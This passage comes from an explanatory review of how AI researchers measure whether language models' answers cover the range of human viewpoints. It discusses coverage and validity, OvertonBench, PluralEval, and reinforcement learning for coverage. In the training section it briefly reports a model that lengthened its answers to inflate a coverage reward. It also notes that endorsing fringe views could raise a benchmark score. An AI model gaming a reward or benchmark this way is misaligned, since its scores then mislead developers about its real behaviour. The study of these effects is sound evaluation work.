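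Another check also found no link between the score and differences of interpretation. The therapist who wrote the cases designed seven of them to allow several distinct readings, and these scored 1.68, slightly below the other cases. The score may be insensitive to such differences, or the seven cases may be less open than intended, since nobody else had rated their openness. Scores varied more by clinical problem, with averages from 1.63 for trauma to 1.77 for depression.

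The models did differ consistently in how far their texts were from the rest. Model identity accounted for 47 percent of the variation in this distance, and the case accounted for 20 percent. But texts of unusual length tended to be further from the others, and length varied mainly by model, so part of the effect may be stylistic.

Which model differs most from the others also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4o was the furthest from the others in 67 percent of runs in an earlier three-model test on the same cases, but in only 20 percent of runs with all sixteen. A tool that shows users the most divergent answer could therefore pick a different model if models were added or removed, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

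## Coverage of the views people hold

A count of positions does not show whether anyone holds them. If a model answers the car question with a ban, a tunnel and a lottery for driving permits, its answers contain three positions, but most residents may want something else. To find out whether a model's answers match what people think, researchers need a list of human views for comparison.

### Coverage and validity

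Let *H* be the list of views that people hold on a question, and *M* the list of views in a model's output. Two shares describe how well they match:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H|} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|M|}$$

Viewpoint coverage is the share of views on the human list that appear in the model's output. Validity is the share of views in the model's output that people support. Search engineers call these recall and precision. Suppose residents hold the four positions in Set B and a model proposes a ban, a tax and a tunnel. Two of the three proposals are in Set B, so coverage is 2/4 = 0.50 and validity is 2/3 = 0.67.

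Either measure is easy to game on its own. A model that always favours the ban has a validity of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. A model that lists a hundred conceivable policies, including the residents' four, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.04. The usual way to combine the two measures is the harmonic mean, which is 0.40 for the first model and 0.08 for the second, but it doesn't show whether a model has low validity or low coverage.

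Validity also depends on how complete the list of human views is. If a survey missed the residents who want a tunnel, support for a tunnel counts as a view nobody holds.

### Distance from individual human responses

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured versions of both quantities without sorting texts into views. They gave five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three creative tasks, such as suggesting uses for a rope. They embedded the models' responses and human responses to the same tasks. A human response counts as covered if at least one model response lies within a set distance of it. A model response counts as valid if it lies within that distance of at least one human response. The distance is the median distance from a human response to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour.

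To find out what score is achievable, the researchers also treated a second human sample of the same size as if a model had written it. The table shows results for the rope task.

| Source of the responses | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0.3 | 0.095 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1.0 | 0.372 | 0.947 |
| Second human sample | 0.889 | 0.900 |

At the low temperature, nearly everything the model suggested resembled a human suggestion, but its suggestions came close to fewer than a tenth of the human ones. Raising the temperature quadrupled coverage and slightly lowered validity. In the human row, a tenth of the human responses fell outside the range of the first human sample, so a validity of 0.9 does not mean that a tenth of a model's ideas are ones nobody has.

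In all three tasks, the models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses. Pooling the output of several models helped, but each added model contributed less, and the pool still covered less than the second human sample.

This method counts every covered response separately, so an idea that many people express counts many times. In an example from the paper, "Lasso cattle" and "Lasso cows and steer" are two covered responses. Closeness is also a weaker sign of similarity for longer texts. When two people and two language models checked matched pairs, they judged 77 percent of the covered rope uses clearly similar to the nearest model response. For Harry Potter stories, they judged 52 percent clearly similar in theme and only 32 percent in events. Contested questions would be even harder, because embeddings often place a claim close to its denial, so an essay for a ban could count as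 covering an essay against it.

### OvertonBench

Another approach is to ask people whether an answer represents them. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,208 participants who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions in their benchmark, OvertonBench, 15 are political and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as "Are soulmates real?".

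Each participant took three questions, with three tasks for each one:

- They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
- They read answers from eight models and rated how far each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
- They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements, mostly by other participants.

This produced 28,992 ratings, with about 60 participants per question.

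A program then grouped the participants by their votes, using a method adapted from the deliberation platform Polis. It counted two people as close if they voted alike on the statements both had seen. The program tried many settings for each question and kept the grouping with the clearest separation. Each group stands for one viewpoint, and the program found an average of 9.6 groups on the political questions and 7.1 on the others.

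This method has the advantage of not relying on an embedding or a language model to determine whether two texts agree. Members approved of 85 percent of the statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups. The second figure is high partly because people can approve of several compatible positions. A group is therefore a set of people who approve of similar statements, and it does not always correspond to a single position.

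A model's answer covers a group if the group's members give it a mean rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The model's score on a question is the share of groups covered, and its OvertonScore is the average of these scores across questions. A weighted version counts each group in proportion to its size.

The mean is sometimes stricter than the paper's formal definition, under which an answer covers a view if most of the people who hold it feel represented. If five members give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the mean is 3.4, so the group counts as uncovered.

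On gun control, the program found six groups. If an answer covers only the group that wants stricter laws (about 61 percent of participants) and a group with a mixed position (about 5 percent), its unweighted score is 2/6 = 0.33 and its weighted score is about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores, and the other seven models covered none of the groups.

The unweighted score can also be higher than the weighted one. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight groups, for an unweighted score of 0.50, but those four groups contained only 7 percent of the participants.

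Many groups are very small. On gay conversion therapy, the program found 13 groups among about 61 participants. Three models covered just two groups, which together held 82 percent of the participants. The other 11 groups had one person each. A single rating therefore decides whether each of those viewpoints counts as covered, and each counts as much as the majority's in the unweighted score. Some of these people may hold rare views, but others may be alone because they voted on too few statements to match anyone. The 85 percent approval figure leaves out groups of one, so it does not test them.

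### Scores of the eight models

The eight models date from late 2024 and early 2025. The table shows four of them with two reference points. The scores for individual models are adjusted for how hard each question was.

| Model or reference point | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political | Values and everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
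| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |
| One group per question | 0.169 | 0.524 (largest group) | not given | not given |
| Best of all eight models | 0.687 | 0.768 | not given | not given |

The unweighted scores range from 0.35 to 0.417 (the paper's abstract gives the upper end as 0.41). Only Gemma's score differs from the average by more than chance would explain. Every model scored above 0.169, the score for covering exactly one group per question. On the weighted version, only DeepSeek V3 scored above 0.524, the score for covering only the largest group on each question, so the other models must have missed the largest group on many questions.

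The pooled score of 0.687 counts a group as covered if any of the eight models reached a mean rating of 4. This is a generous test, especially for a group of one, because its only member has eight chances to give a high rating. Even so, the eight models together missed almost a third of the groups.

The ranking depends on the questions. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini went from first to second-last. The ranking also depends somewhat on the threshold. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried four lower thresholds, from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but the median rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.64, so about five of the 28 pairs of models switched order.

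For seven of the models, the researchers also compared coverage with political neutrality, using an earlier study in which people judged which of two answers leaned more towards one party. On the 15 political questions, the correlation was −0.41, so models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, but with only seven models a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. Coverage and neutrality still differ in principle, because a bland answer that takes no position can seem neutral to everyone without representing anyone's view.

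### The automated judge and later models

Repeating the survey for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the political questions. To predict a participant's rating of one answer, Gemini received the participant's written view and their ratings of the other seven answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's other seven ratings gave predictions that were off by 0.70, so Gemini was only slightly more accurate.

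The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores. The researchers calculated this by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions and recalculating the ranking. Seven of the eight models in each comparison therefore kept their human ratings, which makes a high correlation likely. Comparing the eight automated scores directly with the eight human scores gives a rank correlation of only 0.26.

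Most of the difference comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got the second-lowest score from people (0.226) and the highest from the judge (0.329). Without it, the correlation is 0.68. A developer who used the judge to choose the most pluralistic of these models would have picked one that people rated among the least pluralistic.

An appendix gives the judge's scores for three models from the second half of 2025 on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini in the same analysis. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 differ from o4-mini by less than the judge's error on Claude, so the order of these three is uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's low score is harder to explain by an error of that size, but only a survey could confirm it. All these models are at least a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models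 of late 2026.

### Feeling represented and having one's view stated

OvertonBench measures whether people feel represented, not whether an answer states their view. Suppose an answer gives one paragraph to each position in Set B. A resident who wants the tax will find that position there, but may rate the answer 3 because most of it argues for other positions. An answer that argues only for the ban may get a 5 from the ban's supporters. An answer that pleases one group could then score higher on the benchmark than one that presents all four positions.

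A test of what an answer states is closer than people's ratings to Overton pluralism as Sorensen and colleagues define it. But people's ratings can detect when an answer caricatures a view, which such a test misses, because the view's supporters are the best judges of whether it has been caricatured.

It is also unclear how close a single answer could come to the maximum score of 1. None of the eight models was told to present every group's view, so the experiment does not show how participants would have rated such an answer. Part of the gap between 0.4 and 1 may come from how people respond to balanced text rather than from missing views.

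### PluralEval

Mundada and colleagues' method, PluralEval, groups opinions extracted from Reddit comments into viewpoints and uses a language model to judge whether an answer expresses each one. It reports both coverage and validity. The comments come from WildSCOPE, their collection of threads from three forums, one on economics, one on politics and one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict.

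Their main finding is that coverage falls when the prompt reveals what the user believes, because models leave out opposing views. Tests that use only questions with no stated belief may therefore overstate the range of views people see in practice, since many users reveal their opinion when they ask. A stated belief also affected how well models judged popularity. GPT-4.1's accuracy at identifying which of two opinions from the conflict forum had more votes fell from 77.4 to 71.2 percent when the prompt included the user's belief.

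In a check of 100 pairs of answers and opinions, the judge model agreed with people 80 percent of the time. Most of its errors were lenient, counting an answer as a match for an opinion on the same topic that differed slightly. Such errors raise both coverage and validity. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models remain sound because the leniency affects every model. This is true only if the judge is equally lenient with each model, and with answers written before and after the user's belief is known.

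A conference reviewer objected that the study by Mundada and colleagues counts views across several answers, whereas a user normally sees one. Another reviewer asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring output as more pluralistic. The researchers replied that annotators would need to know all the crowd's views to judge this. OvertonBench avoids this problem because each participant needs to know only their own view.

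### Single points and their combinations

In Majer and colleagues' study of book reviews, the ranking of the five models by coverage of single points was the exact reverse of their ranking by coverage of combinations of points. The table shows the results when each review came from a different invented persona.

| Source of the reviews | Single points covered | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
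| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 50.4% |

One possible explanation is that the model mentions many points in every review, so its reviews contain a similar mix and fall into the same group. People more often write about one or two things that mattered to them. The measure of combinations is coarse, however, because the researchers sorted each book's reviews into only five groups.

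Coverage of single points is also a weak test because a point counts as covered even if it appears in only one sentence across a hundred reviews. Majer and colleagues therefore compared how often people and models made each point, and found that models still underrepresented the rarer ones. They describe the models' coverage as more "spurious" than systematic.

The star ratings in this study come closest to recording a position, since they give each reader's verdict. Human ratings averaged 3.5 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.30. GPT-4.1 mini's averaged 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.57. Personas lowered its average to 3.5 but raised the standard deviation only to 0.70, so strong praise and strong criticism were still too rare.

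### Training a model for coverage

If coverage can be measured automatically, developers can also train models to increase it. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with small open models. Their reference lists come from a dataset in which a language model wrote perspectives on everyday situations and people reviewed them. During training, the model lists perspectives on a situation and then summarises them in ordinary prose. The reward has three parts:

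- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of the reference list that the model's perspectives match
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of the model's perspectives that do not repeat one another
- up to 0.2 points for following the required format

An embedding model fine-tuned for the task matches the language model's perspectives to the reference perspectives. Each of the language model's perspectives can match only one reference perspective, so a vague sentence cannot count as covering several.

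None of the three parts measures validity, and the experiment showed one way to exploit this. Without the uniqueness reward, the model's answers kept getting longer during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as an attempt to gain coverage by adding text. The length stabilised when training included the uniqueness reward, but uniqueness is a poor substitute for validity because a perspective that nobody holds can still differ from all the others.

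The table compares models on the researchers' own test, which measures how strongly answers entail the reference perspectives, and on an adjusted version of OvertonBench. Unlike the trained model, the prompted models received an explicit instruction to consider several perspectives.

| Model | Own test (0 to 100) | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
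| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved scores on both tests. The small trained model scored well above GPT-5.4 on the first test but slightly below it on OvertonBench. The reference lists in the first test come from the dataset the model was trained on, so part of its lead there is probably due to having learned how that dataset describes perspectives.

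The change to OvertonBench's judge prompt affects how to interpret the second column. According to Fu and colleagues, the original prompt has the judge assess whether a participant would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which often favours answers that take one side. Their new prompt has the judge check whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's. This tests what the answer states instead of whether the participant would feel represented, and the researchers acknowledge that it measures something different.

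These scores are therefore not comparable with the human scores of 0.35 to 0.417. The paper reports only results from the new prompt, so readers cannot tell how much of the trained model's advantage depends on that prompt. The new prompt also leaves out the participant's ratings of other answers. In an early test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the same judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 0.94 points when given only the written view and by 0.64 when also given the ratings.

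The perspectives the trained models give are often reasons rather than separate positions. One sample answer lists ten perspectives on playing video games when there is no work to do, but they support only two positions. Seven, including happiness, autonomy and the right to privacy, favor playing, and three, including productivity, count against it.

### Who chooses the reference list

Every coverage score depends on whose views are on the list. OvertonBench's participants are all English speakers in the United States, although its 45 non-political questions come from a set written by people in many countries. One of these questions asks whether children should look after their parents in old age. If a view on this is common elsewhere but absent from the US sample, a model gets no credit for including it, and a validity score would count it as an error.

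The participants' nationality also influenced the choice of questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues started with 30 political questions and dropped half of them after a pilot study with 100 Americans, partly because nearly all the participants agreed on some. A question that Americans agree on can still divide people in another country. The researchers say that the scores depend on context and that the benchmark needs to cover other populations and languages.

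Language models can influence the list too. The first participants in OvertonBench had no earlier statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied some, including eight written by a language model for each of the 45 non-political questions. In the training study, a language model wrote most of the reference list, and Fu and colleagues warn that it may favour the values of majority groups. High coverage of such a list partly reflects how closely one model's answers match another model's account of what people think.

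A reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their Reddit results as specific to the platform. Votes on comments also measure each opinion's popularity imprecisely, because every opinion extracted from a comment is given the comment's whole score, even if readers voted for only one of them.

OvertonBench also counts every group the program finds, without checking whether the group's view is reasonable. One of its questions asks for a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true, and a model could raise its score by endorsing each group's favourite theory. Removing unreasonable views would prevent this, but it would let the researchers decide which minority opinions a model may ignore.

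Finally, the list of viewpoints comes from a sample, so it may be incomplete. If the 11 single-member groups on conversion therapy are real viewpoints, the simple estimate of sample completeness is 1 − 11/61 = 0.82, so about 18 percent of the population would hold views that are not on the list. If they are grouping errors, the list is more complete than that but includes viewpoints that do not exist. Surveying more people on the same question would help distinguish the two cases, because real minority views should gain members as the sample grows.
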